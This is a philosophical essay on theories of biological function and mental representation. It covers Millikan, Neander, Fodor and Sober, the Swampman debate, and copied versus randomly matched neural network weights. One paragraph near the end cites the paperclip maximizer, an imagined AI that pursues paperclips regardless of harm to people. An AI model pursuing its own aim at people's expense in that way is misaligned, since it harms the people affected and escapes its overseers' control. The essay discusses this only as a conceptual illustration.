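Millikan starts with whatever uses the signal, which in the frog is the machinery that throws out the tongue. This machinery exists because it fed the frog's ancestors. It fed them when the signal coincided with food, whether or not the food was dark, so on her account the signal represents food.

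Critics ask why she stops there. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy one with a crow nearby. The signal might therefore have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about". *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) quotes Neander's example of a male hoverfly. By this reasoning, he makes a mistake whenever he chases an infertile female.

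Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of tracking uninfected food only if something reaching the frog's eyes carried information about infection, and nothing does. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works. It also moves her towards Neander's position, because it means that what the eye can detect limits what the signal can mean.

Neander starts with the detector and argues that selection can favour it for responding to something only if earlier detectors did respond to that thing. The frog's visual system responded to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value, so on her view its signal represents a small dark moving thing. A frog that swallows a pellet has had bad luck, but its visual system has worked perfectly. A frog with brain damage that tries to catch the experimenter's hand does misrepresent what it sees.

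Her account has the opposite problem. The visual system also responds to patterns of light on the retina, so she has to explain why the signal doesn't represent those. Neander answers that responding to the light was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Snapping at dark objects was likewise a means of getting food, but she can deny that the signal represents food because the eye doesn't respond to nutrients as such. Several critics doubt that these two parts of her theory fit together.

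Paul Pietroski's invented animals, the kimu, show how far apart the two theories can be. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red, while Millikan's implies that it represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu would run into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this, and says that the property a state represents need not be the one that causes it.

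But nobody needs to disagree about the kimu's past. Garson and Papineau make this point about the rat whose brain keeps a synapse that responds to red, edible things. Millikan's followers say that the active synapse represents something edible and Neander says that it represents something red, but they agree about what selection favoured. The frog's detector fired at dark specks, this often brought the frog a fly, and the fly fed it. Selection favoured the detector for that whole sequence. A description that mentions only the first step or only the last is incomplete but not false. No change in our interests would add "thumping" or "green" to such a sequence, so at least the function is not observer-relative.

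There may still be no single answer to what the signal represents. Bergman thinks we should accept this. He points out that philosophers can't agree on what a correct theory should imply about the frog, and he thinks the best explanation is that nothing makes one answer right. He compares this to vagueness, and argues that human beliefs can be more definite because people use them in inferences. In a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, he still defends living with the indeterminacy but concludes that it is probably not the same kind of thing as vagueness. That seems right, because "dark speck" and "food" each fit the frog's history perfectly well, so the frog is not a borderline case of anything. As with the mouse and its cheese, an observer's preference for "food" doesn't make it correct.

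### Can a process without a mind select *for* anything?

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor argues that natural selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together, even when one of them, like the colour of the balls in Sober's example, seems to make no causal difference. If you select elephants, and elephants live in Africa, then you have selected things that live in Africa. But elephants might have been selected *for* their big ears and not for living in Africa, even if exactly the same animals had both properties. Fodor can think of only two things that could make this difference.

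One thing that could settle which of two linked traits was selected for is a mind. Fodor imagines Granny, who breeds zinnias for the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but she selects them for their price and may know nothing about their roots. What she selects for depends on what she intends. Natural selection has no intentions, so they can't settle what it selects for.

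The other is a law that animals with one trait always do better than animals with another. If there were such a law, we could use it to work out what would happen if an animal had one trait without the other. Fodor doubts that there are any such laws, because whether a trait is useful depends on almost everything else. Being green is good camouflage only against a green background, and camouflage that hides an animal from predators might also hide it from mates. Neither big nor small animals always do better, since the world is full of both. Fodor concludes that the theory of natural selection can't explain why populations have the traits they do.

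If he were right that nothing else could make the difference, the selected-effects theory would face a serious problem. Hearts that both pump and thump would have spread, but only the way we describe that history would make pumping their function rather than thumping.

Sober's main reply, in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), is that Fodor has overlooked causes. Selection for pumping means that pumping caused animals to survive and reproduce better, and this can be true without a mind or a general law. Fodor comes close to admitting this when he says that the structure of the toy's mechanism makes it true that the toy sorts by shape (in his version the pieces are round or square) and not by colour. Sober asks why nature shouldn't contain mechanisms that do the same.

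Fodor also accepts that we can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by leaving out each in turn. Sober says that biologists can do the same with hearts, at least in principle. They could stop hearts from pumping but let them thump, or muffle the thump but let them pump, and see which change harms the animals. When two genes always occur together, geneticists can disable each in turn to find out which one helps the organism. The experimenters have minds, but that gene would help the organism whether or not anyone did the experiment.

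Sober thinks there are laws of selection too, as long as they specify the circumstances. His example is R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. If animals mate at random, sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, and males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters. This holds for any species that meets these conditions.

Fodor later clarified his position in a letter about polar bears, which Poole quotes. Biologists might say that selection favoured the bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. Fodor agreed that these are different hypotheses, because they imply different things about what would have happened in an orange environment, and that experiments could distinguish them. He objected that the *theory* of natural selection fails to do so. This concedes most of what the selected-effects theory needs. If there is a fact about which property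 helped the bears, their coats can have a function even if no general theory of evolution predicts it.

It may be hopeless to find out what a trait was selected for. Amundson and Lauder (1994), writing about the use of "function" in anatomy, claim that it is "virtually impossible" to identify past selection on a particular structure. This is a good reason for anatomists not to rely on selected-effects functions, but it doesn't make the functions observer-relative.

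The causal reply cannot settle every case. Suppose that no stinging bee ever came near the ancestral ponds. Frogs that would have snapped at bees then did just as well as frogs that would have left them alone. Because this difference never affected whether a frog lived or died, no causal fact determines whether the detector was selected for picking out small dark moving things or small dark moving things other than bees.

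If there had been bees, they might have stung the frogs that snapped at them, and selection might have favoured frogs that avoided them. But that selection never took place. The result also depends on which imaginary ponds we consider, since in some of them the bees might be harmless and edible. Fodor notes that philosophers usually appeal to "nearby" possibilities here but rarely explain what makes a possibility nearby. If a philosopher chooses the ponds, then what was selected for depends on an observer after all.

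The frog's history leaves the question open. If bees arrive tomorrow and a frog snaps at one, there is no fact yet about whether its detector has made a mistake, though later selection might create that fact. Similarly, when an AI system trained in one setting is used in another, there may be no fact about whether it has made a mistake. Where such a fact is missing, as with the choice between "dark speck" and "food", people who give different answers are not each right from their own point of view.

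### Who belongs to the population?

Selection happens within a group of competitors, so the function may also depend on what the group includes. This matters most for Garson's generalized theory, which has to avoid implying that hard rocks have functions because they outlast soft ones.

Garson's first requirement, that the members of a population affect one another's chances, excluded rocks scattered over a beach but not Neander's pile of rocks. He then excluded the pile by requiring each member to affect many others, not just a few neighbours. His critics replied with examples in which the rocks move around more. Peter Schulte imagined rocks smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Brandon Conley suggested a rock tumbler. Any rock in a tumbler can hit any other, so hardness would have a function, and a hard rock that crumbled would be malfunctioning.

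Garson rejects this because his theory is supposed to identify what biologists are talking about when they discuss functions, and biologists don't think that rocks can malfunction.

Going back to the traditional requirement of copying wouldn't solve the problem. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection, but nothing has gone wrong with a crystal that fails to split in two. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they come to outnumber the rough ones, but it would be odd to say their smoothness has a function.

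In 2024 Garson adopted a narrower definition of a population. Its members must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Animals at a water hole do this when they crowd one another out, and also when they help one another reach the water. If two hungry mice race for one food pellet, the faster mouse harms the slower one by eating food the slower one needed. By contrast, a hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing by doing so, and even wears down a little itself.

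This deals with the tumbler, but perhaps not with Schaffner's machine. If there are only a few gaps, a bearing that falls into one keeps others out, which looks a lot like using a common resource. Garson might have to say more about what a resource is.

Pierrick Bourrat raised a different objection. Biologists define "population" in several ways, and Garson seems to have picked the definition that suits him. A conservationist, for instance, may use "the wolf population of Idaho" to mean all the wolves inside a line on a map. Garson replies that a selected-effects theorist can't use this kind of definition, because the investigator decides where to draw the line. Whether wolves affect one another's access to food, however, doesn't depend on any investigator.

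It may still be unclear how much interaction is enough to make a population. This is ordinary vagueness, which Garson compares to asking exactly when a man becomes bald. He says that his definition is "mildly" indeterminate, while one based on boundaries in space and time is "wildly" so. John Matthewson has explored one consequence, that functions might come in degrees because populations do. People chose what to mean by "population", as they do with any word, but once they have adopted Garson's meaning, whether the wolves form a population depends on how the wolves interact.

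A trait can also undergo selection at more than one level. Garson mentions that sexual aggression in water striders, a kind of insect, may help individual males while harming their groups. His own theory allows a similar conflict within one body. An antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and also, because of selection during the animal's lifetime, the function of attacking healthy tissue. Harriet Fagerberg has objected to this, but Garson sees nothing wrong with conflicting functions. An antibody with both functions would still have both if someone described only one.

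### How far back does the history go?

Emus have small wings that are no use for flying. If all past selection counted equally, these wings would still be for flight, because selection favoured the wings of the emu's distant ancestors for enabling flight. Every living emu would then have defective wings.

In the 1990s Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths each proposed a "modern history" view, on which a trait's function is whatever effect led selection to keep it in the recent past, even if selection first favoured it for something else. In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, Griffiths ties a trait's functions to the explanation of its ancestors' fitness. Flight does not help explain the fitness of recent emus, so their wings are vestiges, which selection once favoured for an effect they no longer have.

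The modern-history view lets biologists distinguish why a trait first evolved from what its function is now. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) call the human appendix an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. It evolved because it housed bacteria that break down cellulose, which people no longer need to digest. It still counts as an adaptation because that term refers to why it first evolved, however long ago. But on the modern-history view, it no longer has the function of helping to digest cellulose, so an appendix that can't do this isn't malfunctioning.

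But recent selection may be too strict a requirement. In *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, Schwartz points out that selection may recently have maintained a trait for an effect other than its obvious function, or that the trait may not have varied at all. He therefore accepts continued usefulness in place of recent selection.

"Recent" is also vague. On the modern-history view, the wings of Cummins's safe, well-fed pigeons are still for flying if selection for flight stopped ten generations ago, but not if it stopped millions of years ago. If it stopped at some point in between, their wings are a borderline case.

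It would be a bigger problem if everyone could choose their own period. A palaeontologist might look back ten million years and a conservationist only a hundred, and the same wings would then be for flying relative to one of them but not the other. To avoid this, Griffiths has suggested that the period should be long enough that, given the population's size and the mutation rate of the relevant genes, the trait would have noticeably degenerated if it had been useless. The right period then depends on the trait and the species but not on who is studying them. How much degeneration is noticeable remains vague, but only in the way that ordinary words like "bald" are vague.

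The same question arises for functions that an animal acquires by learning, where the relevant history may span only weeks. Usher describes experiments in which researchers trained monkeys to sort pictures into cats and dogs, and some of the monkeys' brain cells came to respond to cats. The researchers then changed the task, and some of these cells began to respond to a different category. Usher argues that, on a historical theory, the cells should probably still count as representing cats, since they have mostly responded to cats. If the theory's defenders say instead that the latest task counts, he thinks they are really relying on what the cells do now.

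A modern-history theorist can answer that the cells' function depends on the most recent *selection*, not on their longest association or their present behaviour. If the monkey's brain kept the new response because it earned rewards, the cells have gained a new function. If a drug had changed the cells in exactly the same way, they would respond to the same pictures but wouldn't have the new function.

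## What does Swampman show?

A monkey whose brain cells have been altered by a drug still has a past, but philosophers have imagined a person whose body has no history.

### Two accidents

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. Nobody can tell the replica, Swampman, from Davidson. It leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles.

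Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone before. He makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it in the way that gives the word its meaning. Davidson couldn't see how any of Swampman's words meant anything, or how he could have thoughts. He didn't object to accidental or artificial thinkers as such, and thought Swampman only needed time to acquire a past.

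Millikan had published a similar story in 1984. In her version, molecules in random motion happen to form an exact double of you. She held that this double would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. Millikan later compared the two stories in *On Swampkinds*. It mattered to Davidson that Swampman had never learned anything, and to Millikan that her double had no ancestors.

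Davidson used the Swampman story to argue that what people mean depends partly on their past, and Millikan used it to draw out a consequence of her own view. Their critics found the conclusion absurd and instead used the story as an objection to historical theories.

### The argument

As an objection to the selected-effects theory, the argument goes like this:

1. Swampman's body is physically just like Davidson's.
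2. No part of Swampman's body has a history of selection, and nothing with a function produced it.
3. On the selected-effects theory, nothing has a function without a history of one of these kinds.
4. So the theory implies that Swampman's heart isn't for pumping blood.
5. But Swampman's heart *is* for pumping blood.
6. So the theory is false.

Another version is about minds. If teleosemantics is right and nothing in Swampman's head has a function, he has no beliefs or desires, even while he is talking about philosophy. Someone could avoid this conclusion by accepting a selected-effects theory of function for hearts and some other theory for beliefs. Most of the published debate is about minds, but much of it applies to hearts too.

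Defenders of the theory have mostly accepted everything down to step 4. Some deny that Swampman's heart is for pumping. Others say that what we think about an imaginary heart is no evidence against a theory of real ones.

### Cannibal soup

Millikan denies step 5. She says that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Davidson's brain might make equally good soup, but its ancestry gives it the function of thinking, whatever the cannibals want. Millikan therefore agrees with Searle that Swampman's heart has a function only relative to somebody's interests, but she thinks the hearts of ordinary people have a function whatever anyone's interests are.

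She does worry that the dispute might be merely verbal. William James described some campers who argued about whether a man had "gone around" a squirrel. He had walked around its tree, but the squirrel kept moving so that its belly always faced him. He had been north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never behind it. Usually anyone who does one of these things also does the other, so ordinary usage doesn't settle what to say about someone who does only one. Perhaps "function" is similar. Hearts normally have both a useful effect and a history of selection for it, but Swampman's heart has only the useful effect.

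According to Millikan, Neander answered that biologists have already settled a similar question. They define species by descent, so Swampman isn't human, and a cow-like animal that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be a cow. Millikan agrees that biologists talk this way but asks what depends on it.

Her own answer is that some groups are what she calls real kinds, whose members are alike for a reason, so people can learn about many of them by studying a few. Samples of gold are alike because they have the same inner structure. Frogs vary in their genes but are still alike, because their genes are copied from a common pool and selection keeps removing harmful mutations.

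Swampman and Davidson form a tiny real kind, since they have the same inner structure. Anyone who studied Swampman could work out that Davidson spoke French with an accent. Davidson also belongs to a real kind with all other humans, but it doesn't follow that Swampman does. Since humans salivate, Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. But we can infer this about Swampman only because we know he matches one particular human. We can't work out from facts about humans what else might form by chance in a swamp. Possible accidents range by tiny steps from a swamp person to the Eiffel Tower, and Millikan sees no natural boundary between the people and the rest.

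She thinks that beliefs and desires, as psychologists study them, are kinds in the same sense that human beings are, so Swampman has none. He isn't even tall or short, because those words compare people with other members of their species.

This shows that a science of human beings wouldn't cover Swampman, but it less clearly shows that his heart has no function. Many properties, such as being round, don't depend on belonging to a kind with a shared past, and people who accept step 5 may think that having a function is more like being round. Some of them have developed accounts of function on which Swampman's heart has one.

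Millikan's position looks better if the accident produces something that doesn't work. Suppose the lightning struck just after Davidson's heart had stopped for good, so that the replica's heart never beats. Davidson's heart is a failed pump. The replica's heart has the same shape, but it has never pumped anything and doesn't come from anything that did. We could call it a failed pump because it resembles working hearts, but it also resembles many things that were never meant to pump, such as an accurate model of a heart attack victim's heart. Anyone who calls it a failed pump has to explain why working hearts are the right comparison, and can't do so by appealing to ancestry.

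Millikan also argues that Swampman's present abilities don't settle what his thoughts are about. When he thinks of "my wife", we might say he is thinking of Davidson's wife, because she usually sets off that thought. But he might mistake her sister for her and never find out, so we would have to consider what he *would* do in other situations, and then decide which situations count. He might fail to recognise Davidson's wife in a clever disguise, or greet a lookalike from Australia. It's also unclear whether he may wear glasses for the test, or use an electron microscope if he can read the manual. We can't limit the test to normal conditions, because Swampman has no species or past to determine what is normal for him. The frog had the same problem with bees, which its ancestors never met, but Swampman has it in every case.

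### Eating swamp people

David Papineau used to reply to Swampman by saying that a good theory may overrule our intuitions about odd cases. He explains in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* that he changed his mind when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill swamp people for meat. Most people who eat beef think cows may be conscious but can't make plans or form relationships. If Swampman has no beliefs or desires, he can't do those things either, yet it would clearly be wrong to eat him.

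David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had made a similar point about medicine. They imagined surgeons replacing damaged parts of patients' brains with silicon implants to restore their ability to form certain beliefs. An implant that a technician designed could get a function from the technician's purposes. But suppose an exact replica forms by chance in the laboratory, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. It restores the patient's abilities perfectly. It would be absurd for the patient, on learning this, to complain that the implant had no history of selection.

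Papineau accepts both judgements and denies that they count against teleosemantics. Like Millikan, he compares the theory with the claim that water is H2O. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would gladly drink a clear, drinkable liquid that isn't H2O, but that is no evidence about what water is. Chemists claim that H2O is what actually plays the role of water in our world, which leaves open whether something else could. Similarly, according to teleosemantics, states with a history of selection are what actually play the role of beliefs. People would object to eating Swampman because they care about the role.

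Anyone who gives this reply concedes more than Millikan does, and can even say that if there were swamp people, they would have beliefs. But the reply works only if Swampman is imaginary. Papineau says that real swamp people would threaten the theory. Scientists might explain away a few exceptions, but if there were plenty of swamp people, it would be false that selected states play the role of beliefs.

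### The first animal to jump

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been many real cases like Swampman. Suppose a random mutation gives an animal a new inner state that is set off by, say, snakes and makes her jump back. She therefore lives longer and has many offspring, which inherit the state and also jump back from snakes. According to teleosemantics, the state represents snakes in the offspring, where it has a short history of selection, but it represented nothing in their mother. Every type of representation must have started with some animal like her.

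Appealing to gradual evolution doesn't help because, as Peters replies, there must still have been a first animal with the trait, even if it hardly differed from its parents. The mother and her offspring aren't exact duplicates either, but their physical differences don't affect how they respond to snakes.

In a footnote, Peters adds that the argument also works against historical accounts of function. On such accounts, if stripes are for deterring flies, the first stripes that deterred flies weren't for anything.

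It is much easier to accept that the first stripes had no function than to accept the verdict on Swampman. The first stripes were a lucky accident, and the selected-effects theory was meant to distinguish accidents from functions. Peters also mentions a worry of Graham Macdonald's. If the mother's inner state didn't represent snakes, then selection can't have favoured it *for* representing snakes, and it becomes hard to see how representation ever began. But selection could have favoured the state for making animals jump back from snakes, an effect it already had in the mother. An effect becomes a function only after selection has favoured it.

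The argument causes more trouble for philosophers who think that representation explains consciousness. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye each held that a conscious experience is a certain kind of representation, and each explained representation by selection. Peters points out that on their theories, the animal that began the conscious line wasn't itself conscious, although it behaved just like its conscious offspring. Feeling pain would then seem to make no difference to what an animal does, yet surely pain makes people pull their hands away from a hot plate.

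### What water has that history may not

Peter Schulte objected to the comparison with water, and *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau, 2022) sets out his argument. Water is H2O, and it is also the liquid that covers 71% of the earth, but nobody thinks covering 71% of the earth makes it water. Being H2O is special because it explains the other things water does. A history of selection doesn't seem to provide a similar explanation of what beliefs do. Beliefs have their present effects because of the brain's present structure, and Swampman's brain has the same structure without the history.

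Papineau answers that Schulte is asking for the wrong explanation. A particular horse's genes and development explain why it has a mane, but one can also ask why animals with that sort of mane generally have uncloven hooves and eat grass. Papineau thinks something belongs to a kind because of whatever explains why the kind's properties go together. For water this is the molecules, but for horses it is their common descent. Similarly, copies of *Moby-Dick* have the same words in the same order because they all come from one original, not because of anything about their paper.

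Sometimes similar selection explains the resemblance instead. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies independently came to catch insects in the air, and they all have sharp senses and can swoop because selection favoured whatever helped them do it. Papineau thinks systems for representing the world resemble each other for the same kind of reason. Sophisticated eyes evolved separately dozens of times, yet the systems that use them tend to share features, such as recognising the same thing from different angles and adjusting their responses by learning. Selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances explains why these features go together, so Papineau thinks representation consists in having that history. He is now firm that Swampman wouldn't represent anything.

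Even if Papineau is right that history explains why there is a general kind for scientists to study, it doesn't explain how any one animal catches a fly. Papineau largely accepts this, and says that histories may not add much to our understanding of how representation works today.

Schulte suggested that teleosemanticists should appeal to the idea that beliefs are *supposed* to be true, and that selection can explain why they are supposed to be. Papineau doubts that the everyday notion of representation includes this idea in any sense that depends on history. But the suggestion seems more promising for functions. People ordinarily think that even a ruined heart is supposed to pump, and its present structure doesn't explain why.

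### Two laboratories

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp*, thinks both sides have misused Swampman. Richmond agrees with Millikan that we can't assume Swampman has beliefs and then use him as a counterexample. But Swampman can still serve as what Richmond calls an illustration of what our explanations of real people depend on.

Suppose a physics student believes that quantum mechanics requires conscious observers. A teacher could ask the student to imagine a laboratory that pops into existence in a universe without minds. The usual explanations of the experiments would work just as well there, so they don't depend on consciousness. The example shows this even though such a laboratory is fantastical. Real experiments use artificial cases too. Researchers offer toads cardboard cutouts to learn which features of prey set off an attack, and the results are informative even though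 the cutouts aren't real prey.

Richmond then imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. They study memory and perception with brain scans, reaction times and computer models. Richmond can't find any respect in which the laboratory with Swampman would do worse. So the scientists' explanations don't need a history of selection to succeed. Teleosemanticists say that we should define representation by its role in science. Richmond concludes that, if they are right, we shouldn't define it by history.

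Millikan's point about real kinds doesn't answer this, because it leaves open which kinds Swampman belongs to. A teleosemanticist would have to name something that the scientists studying Davidson could explain but those studying Swampman could not.

The result depends on what the scientists are trying to explain, though. Suppose one team had a zebra and the other a swamp zebra, and both said that the animal had stripes because stripes had protected its ancestors from flies. The team with the real zebra might be right, but the other team would be wrong. Richmond allows for this by limiting the conclusion to explanations of how a creature's abilities work, not how it came to have them. By the same test, functions that explain why a trait is there need history, while causal-role functions don't.

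### Is history idle?

All of these replies leave one fact about Swampman untouched, which is that he does exactly what Davidson would have done. History affects what a thing does only by way of the structure that it leaves behind. Once we know the structure and the surroundings, the past adds nothing to our predictions:

P(behaviour | structure, surroundings, history) = P(behaviour | structure, surroundings).

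If a thing's function consists in its history, then having that function doesn't make the thing do anything. Papineau accepted this in 2001. He says that calling something a heart implies that hearts survived in the species because they circulated blood, but doesn't describe the physical make-up that lets this particular heart circulate blood.

History can still be useful evidence about structure. Papineau imagines that somebody has turned a bicycle into a spinning wheel. If you understood its mechanics completely, you would learn nothing more about what it can do by hearing that it used to be a bicycle. But if you knew only that it was of some use for spinning cotton, its past could explain many of its quirks. We know far less about brains than about bicycles, so their history can help us in the same way, and the same is true of neural networks.

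A selected-effects theorist can also say that functions were never meant to cause anything, since they only determine what would count as a failure. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a heart will do next.

People who think about AI often want a theory of function to explain what about a thing's arrangement makes it functional. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss hearts that form by chance in a swamp. Ramana Kumar thinks that these hearts have the function of pumping, and that evolution is a "red herring". On his view, having a function is a way for matter to be arranged. Evolution explains how such arrangements came to exist even though they are extremely unlikely to arise by chance, but Kumar wants to know what makes them functional, and their history doesn't answer that. Steve agrees that denying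 functions to swamp hearts is unattractive, though many philosophers have done so.

A selected-effects theorist will answer that Kumar assumes what is in dispute, namely that having a function is a matter of present arrangement. Some properties, such as being somebody's grandchild, are not, and no examination of the grandchild's body would show what being a grandchild consists in. Kumar's stronger point is that if we care about functions because of what functional things can do, then swamp hearts have everything we care about.

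Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, makes a similar point about danger using a standard example in AI safety, the paperclip maximizer. This is an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, regardless of the harm to people. He says that a superintelligent system that behaves this way is no less dangerous if philosophers declare that it has no genuine values. For the purpose of saving humanity, he is content to say that a system values paperclips if it processes information in the right way to produce behaviour aimed at making more of them.

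Abram Demski, who has written about teleosemantics and AI, is less worried about Swampman. He sees a case for defining meaning by history and another for defining it by structure. If he chose history, he would mostly be willing to say that Swampman's thoughts don't refer to anything, because Swampman could arise only through a thermodynamic miracle, and such miracles don't seem important for AI safety.

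Demski is right that nobody needs to prepare for an AI that assembles itself in a swamp, but Petersen's point also applies to systems with ordinary training histories. Such a system might do something its training never favoured, and it would be just as dangerous whether or not anyone called that a malfunction.

### Copied weights and lucky weights

Neural networks allow an unusually exact comparison with Swampman. Suppose a developer trains a network to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones in photographs, and suppose for now that training counts as a kind of selection. The developer then copies the weights onto a second computer. A random number generator with no connection to either computer prints a list of numbers that, by chance, exactly matches the trained weights. Somebody loads these numbers into a third network with the same architecture.

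A network's output for a photograph *x* is *f*(*x*, *w*), where *f* is the calculation that the layout performs and *w* is the list of weights. All three networks have the same *f* and *w*, so as long as the computers do the arithmetic in the same way, the networks will give the same answer to every photograph, including the same wrong answers. Where the weights came from is not an input to the calculation.

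On Millikan's definition, the copied network can inherit a function that the lucky one lacks. The copy has its weights because the original had them. If training had produced different weights, the developer would have copied those instead. The original has its weights because they were good at sorting mushrooms, which is also why the developer wanted a copy. So the copy exists partly because of what its ancestor did. The lucky network would have had the same weights even if the developer had trained the original to recognise birds, or had never trained it at all, so its perfect resemblance to the trained network is a coincidence.

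Whether a text contains a misprint depends on its history of copying. If a printer leaves a sentence out of *Moby-Dick*, the book contains a misprint, because the sentence was in the original. The same incomplete text would contain no misprint if a monkey at a typewriter happened to produce it, because the monkey wasn't copying anything.

Now suppose that a copying error changes one weight, so that the copied network labels death caps as edible. The copy's function is still to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and it is failing to do so. A random list of weights that happened to include the same wrong one would produce a network that makes the same mistake, and people who trusted either network would be poisoned. But the random network wouldn't be failing at anything unless somebody had given it the job of telling the mushrooms apart.

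In practice, people copy weights all the time, but nobody will ever get a large network by luck. A network with a billion weights, each stored as 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The chance of drawing a particular one at random is about 1 in 10 to the power of 4.8 billion.

A laptop could easily match a very small network by chance, however. Four weights with 16 possible values each have only 65,536 possible settings, so random draws would produce a match in a moment. Papineau couldn't dismiss that network as imaginary, but it probably isn't much of a threat to historical theories. Swampman is more troubling for them because he can hold a conversation, while few people would feel sure that four random numbers were *for* anything.

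The numbers also have to arise purely by chance. If somebody keeps drawing random lists, tests each one on photographs and saves the first that sorts mushrooms well, the saved list is there because of what it does, which is much more like selection than like the lightning strike that creates Swampman.

If people found the lucky network's labels reliable and copied its weights for that reason, the copies would meet Millikan's conditions and would have the function of sorting mushrooms, although the first network wouldn't. The first network would be in the position of Peters's animal, whose offspring inherited the jump. Swampman might acquire functions without having descendants. Demski suggests that his brain would quickly start to correct his thoughts as he looked around the swamp, and on Garson's theory, trial-and-error learning could give parts of his brain new functions within his lifetime.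 A network whose weights stay fixed while people use it can't acquire functions in this way.

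## Can function be fixed without history?

Anyone who thinks that Swampman's heart is for pumping needs some present fact that makes it so. Causal-role functions don't depend on the past, but they depend on what an investigator wants to explain. Several philosophers have looked for an account of function that depends on neither the past nor an investigator's interests.

### A tendency to help

Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On the selected-effects theory, no organ in that world has a function. They find this hard to accept, because they think the existence of functions shouldn't depend on whether the theory of evolution is true.

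Their alternative follows the way biologists define fitness, as a tendency to survive and reproduce in certain surroundings. If "the fittest" just meant the animals that happened to survive, "survival of the fittest" would be an empty phrase. Lightning may kill a very fit animal, just as a fragile cup, which tends to break when struck, may never break. Similarly, they say, a trait has a function if it gives a creature a tendency that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat.

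On this propensity theory, a trait can have a function before any selection. In Peters's example, the first animal to jump back from snakes already benefits from it, so its new trait has a function. Biologists can then say that the trait spread *because* it had that function. The theory also seems to need no observer, since whether thick fur improves a bear's chances in the cold doesn't depend on who is asking.

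Bigelow and Pargetter raise a counterexample to their own theory. Since heart sounds help doctors with diagnosis, the theory implies that thumping has the function of alerting doctors. They agree that this sounds wrong. They reply that thumping is an unavoidable by-product of pumping. Hearts would thump whether or not doctors listened, so the benefit does nothing to keep thumping in existence, and they suggest that perhaps the theory should exclude automatic benefits like this one. But selected-effects theorists exclude thumping for a very similar reason.

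This theory also has trouble with a heart that can't pump. Such a heart does nothing for its owner's chances, so on this theory pumping doesn't seem to be its function. The theory does allow a healthy heart to keep its function in a body whose lungs are failing, because the heart would help if the other organs worked normally, but that doesn't cover a heart that has itself failed.

### Contributing to a goal

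Christopher Boorse, who came up with the leaking hose example, defines functions as contributions to a system's goals. As Tugby sets out the definition, X performs the function Z at a certain time if X is doing Z at that time and this contributes to a goal of some goal-directed system. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs a function for the soldier carrying it, even if this happens only once. To *have* a function, X must make its contribution fairly regularly. Boorse also defines an organ's *normal* function as a contribution to survival and reproduction that is typical of such organs in animals of the same species, sex and age group.

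The definition excludes some of the odd functions that Cummins's account allows, such as mist's making rainbows, because mist has no goal that rainbows serve. The definition also covers useful effects that selection may never have favoured. Sea turtles use their flippers to dig holes for their eggs, and Boorse thinks that digging is one of the flippers' functions, whatever they evolved for.

Noses are a harder case because, if most people wore glasses, noses would typically help their owners by holding the glasses up, and this would be a normal function of the nose. Neander thinks this result is clearly wrong. Boorse accepts it and compares noses with the turtles' flippers. His answer is consistent, but it means that a lucky benefit becomes a function just by becoming common.

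Whether Boorse's account can do without an observer depends on whether systems really have goals. He can allow that one activity serves several systems, as when a bird's eating insects helps both the bird and its genes. But his account relies on mid-twentieth-century theories of goals inspired by self-correcting machines. Those theories identify a goal by how reliably a system reaches it, and Tugby points out that this leaves the goal unclear when the system never reaches it. If a baby cries at night and his parents sleep through it, his behaviour doesn't determine whether he wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Tugby thinks there must be an answer, and looks for it in powers that are by their nature directed at particular outcomes and can't be explained in other terms. Without such powers, there may be no answer unless an observer supplies one.

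### Keeping the system going

A candle flame keeps itself burning. Its heat vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for combustion and draws in fresh oxygen. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use systems like this to show how something can exist because of its effects without having any ancestors. They also argue that the standard for how such a system should work comes from the system itself, whatever anyone thinks, because its processes must work in certain ways for it to continue existing.

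They don't think that the parts of a flame have functions, because everything in the flame contributes to one single pattern. On their account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The system produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

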